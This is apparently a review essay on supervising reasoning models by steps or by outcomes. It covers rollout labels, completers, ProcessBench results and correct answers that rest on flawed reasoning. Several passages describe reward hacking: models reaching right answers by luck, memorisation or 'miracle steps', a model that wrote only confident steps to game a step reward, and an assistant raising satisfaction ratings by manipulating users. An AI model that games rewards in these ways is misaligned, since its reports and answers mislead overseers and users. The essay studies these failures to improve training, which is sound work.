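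Step labels needn't cover every step to help with solutions longer than the critical horizon. An intermediate check reveals the effects of earlier steps sooner than the final outcome would. If the critical horizon is 110 steps, a 300-step solution needs at least two checks, and placing them after steps 100 and 200 makes the longest stretch without a check as short as possible. This suggests a modest use for human judgment, with a person periodically confirming that the work so far is sound.

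It is unclear how much the horizon matters for current models. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in simulated processes where η was set in advance. The experiments with language models tested other parts of the theory, and the paper leaves estimating η from data to future work. If η for a real reasoning model is 0.99, the horizon with a million runs would be more than 1,100 steps, and many tasks would be much shorter than that.

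### Why the two results don't conflict

Outcomes can be enough in one setting and almost useless in another, as a lock with 20 two-way switches shows. The lock opens only when every switch is right. If a click confirmed each correct switch, one attempt would reveal the whole combination, since any switch that didn't click must belong in the other position. Without the clicks, a policy that sets the switches at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts, and all the failed attempts produce the same result.

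Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't help with this policy, for a reason that depends on how the lock is described. If the description of each situation records only which switch comes next, coverage is excellent. The random policy makes each correct choice half the time, so C(π) is 2 for the policy that opens the lock. But the theorem doesn't apply, because it needs the outcome to be a sum of rewards for separate switches, and 19 correct switches earn nothing. If the description also records whether every switch so far is right, the outcome is such a sum, with the whole reward on the last step. But the random policy completes the combination so rarely that C(π) rises to about a million, and the bound, though still true, is too loose to be useful.

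Emadi gives the coverage explanation, which is that C(π) grows exponentially with length when any step may fail. Ren and Xie prove that when success requires every step to succeed, an exponential amount of data may be necessary even though C(π) is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories to get the average shortfall from the best policy below one-eighth.

The lock is a worst case. A trainer who can choose which settings to try, and who has seen the lock open once, needs only 20 more attempts to confirm what each switch does, by flipping one at a time and checking whether the lock still opens. Reasoning models also start training with tendencies that make them right far more often than random guessing would. Still, the lock shows how much an outcome-derived label can help. A trainer with a realistic number of runs might never open it without the clicks,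 even though unlimited runs would eventually reveal the same information.

Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's total reward, while Emadi bounds the difficulty of judging one step. If final outcomes look nearly the same whether or not step 5 was valid, a trainer can't learn its validity from them. Misjudging that step also does little harm if the trainer wants only right answers and the rest of the policy stays as it is. The harm becomes serious when getting step 5 right would help only after later steps improve, just as a correct first switch helps only when the other 19 are correct too.

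### One objective for steps and outcomes

Jia and colleagues and Emadi assume that step labels and outcomes serve the same objective. In Jia and colleagues' model, the step rewards add up to the outcome, and in Emadi's, the outcome is a success only if every step is valid. A trainer can therefore use the theory to work out how much data step labels save in pursuing that objective, but not whether the objective leaves something out.

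Jia and colleagues mention that process supervision can correct a model that makes a mistake midway and still reaches the right answer. Their theorem can't account for that benefit because it compares policies by total reward, so two trajectories with the same total are equally good regardless of their steps. Emadi assumes that a run with an invalid step always fails, which rules out such cases.

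Neither model covers the hospital's ban on billing records, for the same reason, and collecting ten times as many outcomes would not change that. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process supervision seen in experiments probably reflects weaknesses in current algorithms rather than a shortage of information in outcomes. That may be true of labels that stand in for final results, but it gives the hospital no reason to drop a label that marks the use of forbidden data.

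## A valid step is not the same as a step likely to succeed

A mathematical error, unlike the use of forbidden data, usually lowers a model's chance of reaching the right answer. Trainers who label steps with rollouts therefore often use the probability of success as a proxy for a step's validity. But a model can be unlikely to succeed after a valid step, or likely to succeed after an invalid one.

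Consider the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. The quick method is to notice that 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1. Since 100 = 3 × 33 + 1, the answer is 2. A small language model without a calculator might write any of these four steps:

| | Likely to end at 2 | Unlikely to end at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2³ = 8, which leaves remainder 1. | 2¹⁰⁰ = 1024¹⁰, which I will multiply out. |
| Invalid | 100 = 3 × 33 + 2. | 2¹⁰⁰ = 2 × 100 = 200. |

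The line about 1024¹⁰ is true but unhelpful. The product has 31 digits, and a small model will probably slip somewhere in the multiplication.

The false line "100 = 3 × 33 + 2" can still lead to the right answer in two ways. The model might correct the remainder to 1, since 3 × 33 is 99. Or a second error might cancel the first. Starting from 2⁰, the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 and so on when divided by 7. An exponent that leaves 2 when divided by 3 corresponds to the third entry, 4. But if the model treats the list as starting at 2¹, it would take the second entry, 2, which is the right answer.

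A lucky guess is also an invalid step that is likely to succeed. "The base is 2, so the remainder is 2" is bad reasoning, but 2 is the right answer, and the model only has to repeat it.

A step's row depends only on the step and the work before it, so it stays the same whichever model continues from there. Its column also depends on that model. The line about 1024¹⁰ would move into the left column if the model had a calculator, and "100 = 3 × 33 + 2" would move into the right column if the model never checked its work and read the list correctly.

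### Labels that depend on who finishes the solution

Researchers call the model that writes the continuations the *completer*. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of rollout label in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a small and a large completer each write eight continuations from two of the steps above. The large one tends to abandon the long multiplication and look for a pattern, and it usually checks its division.

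| Step | Small completer: success rate | Small completer: chance that the hard label is 1 | Large completer: success rate | Large completer: chance that the hard label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ = 1024¹⁰ (valid) | 5% | 34% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 100 = 3 × 33 + 2 (invalid) | 10% | 57% | 90% | almost 100% |

On average, the false step scores higher than the true one with the small completer, and the two score about the same with the large completer. A person's validity marks for the two steps would not depend on which completer was used.

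Real completers disagree too. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), two completers of similar size assigned hard labels to the steps of 1,000 solutions. They agreed on only 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions.

A larger completer does not necessarily produce labels closer to human judgment. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with the human marks in PRM800K and found that they agreed on 61% to 67% of steps. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, two points more than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters did as well as any of the seven.

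Reward models trained on such labels can score invalid steps high and valid steps low. One of Xie and colleagues' models gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The same model gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

### A completer that repairs every error

In the extreme case, a completer repairs every error and always reaches the right answer. Every step then has a success probability of 1, even a false one like "2¹⁰⁰ = 200", so every hard or soft label is also 1. Because the labels never vary, they have zero entropy and can't carry any information about validity, no matter how many rollouts are run.

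Hard labels become nearly useless well before that point. Suppose the completer repairs an invalid step with probability r in each rollout, and succeeds whenever it makes the repair or starts from a valid step. With eight rollouts, an invalid step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − r)⁸. It gets a perfect soft label, as a valid step does, with probability r⁸.

| Chance of repair, r | Invalid step gets a hard label of 1 | Invalid step gets a soft label of 1 |
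|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | almost always | 43% |
| 0.99 | almost always | 92% |

A completer that always fails would be just as uninformative, since every label would be 0. As a weak completer improves, it makes fewer mistakes after valid steps, which makes the labels more accurate, but it also corrects more invalid steps, which makes them less accurate.

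Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found signs of both effects. They tested four small completers on ProcessBench, 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. When a completer flagged an error too early, the problem was usually one it seldom solved from scratch, so it had presumably failed to reach the right answer from a valid step. When the strongest completer flagged an error too late, it had repaired the real first error, and this happened mostly on problems it usually solved. Even so, labels were wrong less often overall on problems that a completer could solve, so for completers this weak, greater ability still seems to have done more good than harm. The extreme case implies that this will eventually reverse, but it doesn't show at what level of ability.

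The ideal completer for labelling validity would therefore continue perfectly from valid steps and carry every error through to the end. It would not be the best problem solver, and developers train reasoning models to do almost the opposite, because checking and revising earlier work helps them reach correct answers. Even with the ideal completer, the invalid step "The base is 2, so the remainder is 2" would be labelled valid.

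### When a solution corrects itself

Reasoning models often repair errors within a single solution, so labelers need a rule for the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats a solution as wrong from its first error onward. Yang and colleagues instead mark a step as incorrect if it builds on an uncorrected error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach.

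Existing reward models handled such recoveries badly. Yang and colleagues tested how accurately three public reward models judged whether solutions were correct. All the solutions had right final answers, but some contained errors that later steps corrected. The best model's accuracy fell from 98% on the error-free solutions to 88% on the corrected ones. Accuracy fell from 79% to 27% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of rollout labels.

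They also tested reward models on individual steps from self-correcting solutions. One that they had trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels accepted 99% of the valid steps, but only 61% of the steps it accepted were valid. This is roughly what one would expect if training on rollout labels had made it overlook errors. But rollout labelling can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K did almost as badly. It accepted 96% of the valid steps, and 64% of the steps it accepted were valid. The PRM800K labellers had mostly stopped at the first error, so their labels provided few examples of recovery.

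A better-controlled experiment trained two reward models on the same solutions, which contained about a million steps. One learned from rollout labels and the other from the judgments of a reasoning model that followed Yang and colleagues' rules. Each reward model then chose among 64 attempts at each problem from a MATH test set. The one trained on rollout labels chose a right answer 76.0% of the time, and the other did so 78.6% of the time. Direct judgment had a modest advantage, but the test measured whether final answers were right, not whether steps were valid.

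### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, compared sources of labels more directly. They trained reward models on labels from rollouts, a judge model and people, and evaluated each reward model in two ways.

The first test, best-of-8, measures how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. A language model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores every step. The researchers multiply each solution's step scores and keep the solution with the highest product. They report how often the chosen solution's final answer is right, averaged over seven sets of problems.

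ProcessBench measures how well a reward model finds errors. The reward model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them:

F1 = 2 × A<sub>error</sub> × A<sub>correct</sub> / (A<sub>error</sub> + A<sub>correct</sub>)

A model that never flagged an error would score zero, even if it recognised every error-free solution. The researchers average F1 over four sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

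| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same solutions as the Qwen rollouts | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels chose right answers slightly more often than the one trained on human labels, but was much worse at finding errors. One explanation is that best-of-8 scores only the final answer, so a reward model that misses faulty steps still gets full credit for choosing a solution that ends correctly. A stricter model may reject that solution in favour of one with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues checked right answers by hand and found that many rested on flawed steps, especially on harder problems.

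The best-of-8 difference is too small to be strong evidence by itself. A majority vote among the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, and none of the four reward models matched that.

The ProcessBench difference is large and depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels had the better F1, 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained model scored 19.8 against 44.3, and it recognised only 54% of the error-free solutions against 86%. This would be expected if many steps fall in the table's valid but unlikely cell. Completers often fail on hard problems even after a valid step, so rollouts give many valid steps low labels.

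The team found further support for this when they varied how many of eight rollouts had to succeed before they labelled a step correct. Requiring only one success worked best, and both test results got worse as they raised the threshold. With these completers, wrongly failing valid steps was apparently a bigger problem than passing errors that they later repaired.

The comparison between rollouts and people isn't fully controlled, because PRM800K and the Qwen team's data contain different solutions. The comparison with the judge model is better controlled, since it uses the same 860,000 solutions, and it gives a smaller gap of 6.4 points. The judge was a general model with 72 billion parameters, so some of its advantage may come from its mathematical ability.

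### How to combine the scores

Validity scores and success probabilities also call for different ways of scoring a whole solution. If each step's score is the chance that the step is valid given valid work before it, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is valid. The errors in the baker's solution lower the product to about 0.004, but using only the last score, 0.90, would miss them.

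A success probability already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying the probabilities from each step penalises a solution for uncertainty that later steps have resolved. Suppose one solution's success probabilities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, and another's are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The first solution is now much more likely to end correctly, but its product is lower, at 0.33 against 0.38.

Zhang and colleagues report that the last score works better for reward models trained on rollouts, and that the product or the minimum works better for those trained on human or judge labels. They see this as further evidence that the two kinds of model estimate different things. Their detailed best-of-8 results give that conclusion only weak support. These two reward models were fine-tuned from the same base model:

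| Source of labels | Model writing the solutions | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 7 billion parameters | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| People, PRM800K | 7 billion parameters | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 72 billion parameters | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| People, PRM800K | 72 billion parameters | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

The expected pattern appears when the smaller model writes the solutions. When the larger one writes them, the choice of rule makes almost no difference for the reward model trained on rollouts. Even with the smaller model's solutions, two other public models trained the Math-Shepherd way did better with the product than with the last score. Gadetsky and colleagues designed their reward model to estimate step validity, yet its last score chose answers marginally better than the product did. The mathematical reason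 for using different rules is sound, but these differences are too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence.

### Is the gap just noise?

Many researchers treat the shortcomings of rollout labels as noise that better methods can remove. That is partly right, but the word covers two different problems. Let v be 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, and let q be the step's success probability with a given completer. A soft label from K independent rollouts then has an expected squared error, as an estimate of validity, of

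(q − v)² + q(1 − q)/K

The first term is the squared difference between the two targets, and it doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as rollouts are added. If a completer repairs an invalid step in 90% of rollouts, the first term is 0.81, and the second is about 0.01 with eight rollouts and 0.0001 with 800. Going from eight rollouts to 800 therefore reduces the total only from about 0.82 to 0.81.

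Li and colleagues' method reduces only the damage from sampling noise. It preserved reward models' ability to find wrong steps but did not improve it.

Other methods try to correct for the completer's weakness on hard problems. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, divide the estimated chance of success after a step by the estimated chance from the start, and fail the step if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Ding and colleagues use a similar ratio, capped at 1, as the label itself. If a completer solves a problem 20% of the time from scratch and 15% of the time after a valid step, the step's label is 0.75 instead of 0.15. Ding and colleagues also use softer labels for steps just before the apparent first error, because completers often locate the error too late.

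The results are serious evidence for the noise explanation. A reward model trained on 197,000 samples labelled this way reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K. Ding and colleagues used no human step labels for training, although they studied the pattern of errors on ProcessBench and tested their settings there. Labels derived from outcomes can evidently predict validity quite well.

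However, the advantage came from the easier problems. Both models scored about 44 on Omni-MATH, and on OlympiadBench the model trained on human labels scored 50.7, compared with 45.9 for the model trained on rollouts. In those two sets, the model trained on rollouts still recognised only about half of the error-free solutions, while the model trained on human labels recognised more than 86%. Dividing by the completer's success rate also can't help if the completer repairs every error, because both success rates would then be 1, and so would every corrected label.

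Xie and colleagues use a judge model to check whether each successful continuation corrected the step under evaluation. If it did, they count that continuation as a failure. In a second stage, they repeatedly retrain the reward model, replacing labels that differ sharply from its predictions. The average F1 rose from 30.4 with uncorrected labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

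The first of these gains came from reading the continuations as well as checking their answers. Two continuations with the same outcome can now give a step different labels if only one of them repaired the step. The corrected label is therefore no longer derived from outcomes alone, although Xie and colleagues describe their method as removing noise.

### Where results stood in 2026

In Xie and colleagues' January 2026 comparison, the best small reward model for finding errors was one the Qwen team had released a year earlier. To train it, the Qwen team started with rollout labels and kept only the solutions where a judge model agreed about the location of the error. The Qwen model's F1 was 73.5, compared with 57.4 for Xie and colleagues' own method. They attribute most of that gap to the size of the Qwen team's training set, which had about 1.5 million samples to their 128,000. This is plausible,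 but the two sets also differed in how much their labels relied on a large model's judgment.

The source of the labels matters much less for choosing answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two matching reward models, one with PRM800K's labels and one without any. The models' best-of-8 accuracies were 60.0% and 60.1%, respectively. The researchers conclude that a reward model can be useful without locating errors exactly. This result is a good reason to keep using cheap labels to select answers, but not to trust them to check how a model reached its answer.

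Developers increasingly treat validity and success probability as separate quantities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says the two "could be orthogonal", since one concerns the work so far and the other what will follow. That overstates the separation in ordinary mathematics, where errors usually reduce the chance of success. *AgentPRM* (2025) deliberately scores a model's actions during a task by their expected future success and the progress made between steps. This makes sense for an action such as opening a web page, which may be helpful but isn't an inference that could be judged valid. Zhang and colleagues also think success estimates suit searches for the next step, because a valid step may not lead to a solution.

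To assess validity itself, a capable model can instead read the work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9 on ProcessBench without special training as a reward model. Yang and colleagues had people review several models' step judgments and the reasons given for them. The reviewers accepted 96% of the judgments from o1, a stronger reasoning model, but only 67% of those from GPT-4o. A model that reasons better can therefore judge validity better, even though its skill at repairing errors makes its rollouts less informative.

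## How often correct answers rest on invalid steps

A trainer could mostly ignore the difference between a correct answer and a valid solution if correct answers rarely rested on invalid steps. The measured share of correct solutions with invalid steps ranges from about 3% on grade-school problems to nearly half on questions that researchers chose because a weaker model had never solved them with valid reasoning.

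### Two error rates on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems where the written solution contains at least one wrong step.

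They reported trace errors separately for a safety reason. A developer with an answer key can easily discard solutions with wrong final answers, so errors in solutions with correct answers are more worrying. A tutoring program, for example, needs to show a student correct steps, and the key can't filter out a bad explanation that ends in the right number.

To measure trace error, people looked for the first major mistake in each of 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models. They counted a step as a major mistake if it was false, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Because of the second condition, the labels depend slightly on a step's chances of leading to the correct solution, as well as on its validity.

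Some models started from only five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer. Others were trained to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range of trace error |
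|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Right answers only | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
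| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's scores | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The models in the first two rows have almost the same final-answer error but very different trace errors. Combining the two rates shows that the model trained only on right answers gave a right answer with no faulty step on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the model trained on human solutions. That gap is more than seven points, but a developer who looked only at final answers would see a gap of about one point.

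The lower figure in the last column counts an error only if both annotators saw one, and the upper figure counts an error if either did. The ranges in the first two rows overlap substantially, so the difference between those rows could be smaller than it looks. Outcome reward models also reduced trace error considerably, apparently because they had learned to judge steps much as people did.

One of the correct answers with an invalid step came from a problem asking how many face masks someone uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12, which was the right answer.

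### What flawed successes do to a reward model

Flawed successes can also mislead a reward model that learns from final answers. Lightman and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment with small models. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. The baker's solution shows how the labels can differ:

| Source of labels | Label for the baker's solution |
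|---|---|
| Answer key | correct |
| Large process reward model, one verdict per solution | incorrect |
| Large process reward model, step by step | first mistake at step 2 |

The answer key and the large model's single verdict each provide one bit per solution, so their results can differ only because they pass different solutions. The large model also produces the step labels, so a difference between the results from its single verdict and its step labels mostly reflects the value of locating the mistake.

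Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on three kinds of labels: step labels, a large model's single verdict on each solution, and a check of the final answer against the answer key. Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions to each test problem and was scored on whether the chosen solution's final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, but single verdicts were also noticeably better than the answer key. The researchers attribute this second gap to solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps, which the answer key labels as correct. Reward models were better at picking right answers when their training data did not treat every right answer as a good solution. The large model's verdicts may also have been easier for a smaller model to learn, which would account for some of the gap.

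Lightman and colleagues considered the single verdict the more relevant baseline because they thought flawed successes were arguably a bigger problem in the MATH dataset than elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that the difference between process-based and outcome-based feedback is smaller in mathematics than in other domains. These views are compatible if they concern different failures. Flawed successes occur in mathematics because a short numerical answer is easy to reach by accident. But mathematical errors rarely help a model reach the correct answer, whereas manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

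### Counts on harder problems

In a manual check, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger share of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning when problems are harder, with a higher share on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. This could happen even if flawed reasoning reached the correct answer equally often on all problems, because sound reasoning succeeds less often on hard ones. Suppose flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer in 5% of attempts at any problem. If sound reasoning does so in another 80% of attempts, about 6% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, but that share rises to half if sound reasoning succeeds in only another 5%.

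*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as SCAN, found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct solutions from three models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The flaws were most common on problems that a model seldom solved. Another language model judged the solutions. Some of the models tested as judges were too strict, treating details such as an unsimplified fraction as errors, so the true rate might be lower.

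Human experts have found the same thing outside mathematics. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 2,500 problems in science, engineering and mathematics from open and commercial models. Annotators classed 17% of all the solutions as lucky guesses, with a right answer but a faulty derivation. The share among solutions with right answers must be higher if any of the solutions had wrong answers.

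Another measure is how many problems a model can solve soundly given many attempts. Standard Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts ends in the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires that attempt's reasoning to be sound. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four reach the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. For two attempts drawn at random from the eight, standard Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, while verified Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

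Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but produced a verified sound solution on only 27%. It therefore never produced a sound solution to about half the problems it seemed able to solve. Using this many attempts exaggerates the effect of luck, since a fluke that happens once in 500 attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024.

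With the help of four annotators, Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws they found into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | writing the correct x = 1003 after confused work, with no justification | 21 |
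| Unproved assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Harmless error | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws vary in seriousness. Someone who fails to rule out x = 0 may still have a basically sound method, but cancelling the 6s would fail on almost any other fraction. So two careful judges could report quite different rates for the same solutions.

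Miracle steps seem to depend on the model having access to the answer before it finishes reasoning. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had miracle steps, compared with 63% where it had other flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised many answers before this training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

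Larger models also reached right answers through invalid steps. Mang and colleagues gave four leading 2025 models 32 questions on which all of the small model's right answers had been flawed. The share of right answers that were flawed was 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The choice of questions inflates these figures, and later models may well do better.

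### What happens when training stops rewarding them

A correct answer with flawed steps can be a useful training example for a weak model but a bad one for a stronger model. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed steps stayed at about 30%. In another run, they treated such answers as failures, and the model improved more gradually at first but later became more accurate. Early in training, a model may have few sound solutions to learn from, and a flawed one can still contain many good steps. Once sound solutions are common, rewarding flawed ones equally reinforces flawed steps the model no longer needs to learn from.

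Ding and colleagues designed a reward that makes this switch automatically. A correct answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. They trained with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

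| | Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Average reward | Effect on flawed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | more likely |
| Later group | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | less likely |

The switch happens once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Compared with ordinary outcome training, this reward lowered the share of flawed solutions and improved final answers on two years of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

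Other groups have improved final answers by judging the reasoning. Wang and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only when both its answer and its derivation were correct. Its accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 7 to 9 percentage points higher than when only the answer was rewarded. Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from a model that graded each solution against a rubric for that problem. Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 63%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and provided the scores used to train the grader, so the benefit may have come partly from a stronger model's mathematical knowledge.

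Rewarding sound reasoning produced more right answers than rewarding right answers did, probably because the researchers tested the models on new problems. A memorised answer or errors that happen to cancel out earn full reward on a training problem but are little help on new ones. Unlimited rollouts on the training problems wouldn't reveal this weakness, although outcomes on enough new problems might. A validity label can therefore be independent of the outcomes on one problem and still help predict outcomes on others.

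Judging steps can also go wrong. When Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the proportion of steps before the first mistake, the model learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Its progress stalled after an early gain.

### The argument that outcomes favour sound reasoning

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding right answers should make sound reasoning more common without anyone judging a step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a version of this claim for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is sound. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the chance after unsound reasoning. The average reward is then

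μ = pα + (1 − p)β

GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ. On average, the result for each kind of reasoning is

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues justify assuming that α is greater than β by arguing that language models acquire strong logical habits in pretraining. The proof also assumes that each group is large enough to give stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers.

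The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one category, which can conceal a successful shortcut. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem fall into three groups:

| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 40% | 90% | +0.72 |
| Reliable but unsound shortcut | 10% | 100% | +0.92 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 50% | 16% | −0.76 |

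Here α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, so the assumption holds comfortably. At first, training makes sound derivations more common, mainly by displacing the other unsound attempts, but it favours the shortcut even more. As the unsuccessful attempts disappear, β rises towards 1 and eventually exceeds α, and training then replaces sound derivations with the shortcut. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but they acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training might then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They suggest human feedback as one remedy.

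The assumption is most plausible in mathematics. It fails in the hospital example and in the case of an assistant that raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

Wen and colleagues also tested the argument on a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training. Other researchers had found that an untrained model often catches up with a trained one on standard Pass@K if both get enough attempts, and some concluded that training only makes existing abilities easier to use. Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K, which, like verified Pass@N, requires sound reasoning as well as a right answer. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead with up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on a set that included many physics problems.

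In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of right answers backed by sound reasoning grew from the first training steps. This supports the theorem but conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that the flawed share barely changed. The two groups trained different models and used different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Even in Wen and colleagues' run, many right answers still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 training steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time. By then the outcome reward provided little training signal on those questions, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward.

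### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Sound reasoning on the page is of limited use to a supervisor if the model had already settled on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this with two scores. The first, causal importance, comes from cutting off the reasoning at each point and forcing the model to answer. If p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of its original answer after k of the T tokens, then

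causal importance = average over k of JS(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sub>T</sub>)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability from the start, causal importance is zero. If the probability stays at 10% for the first nine-tenths of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, causal importance is about 0.48 bits.

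The second score, sufficiency, measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers remove the answer from the text and have another language model work it out twice, once with the original question and once without the question. Sufficiency is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, and neither score measures whether the steps are valid.

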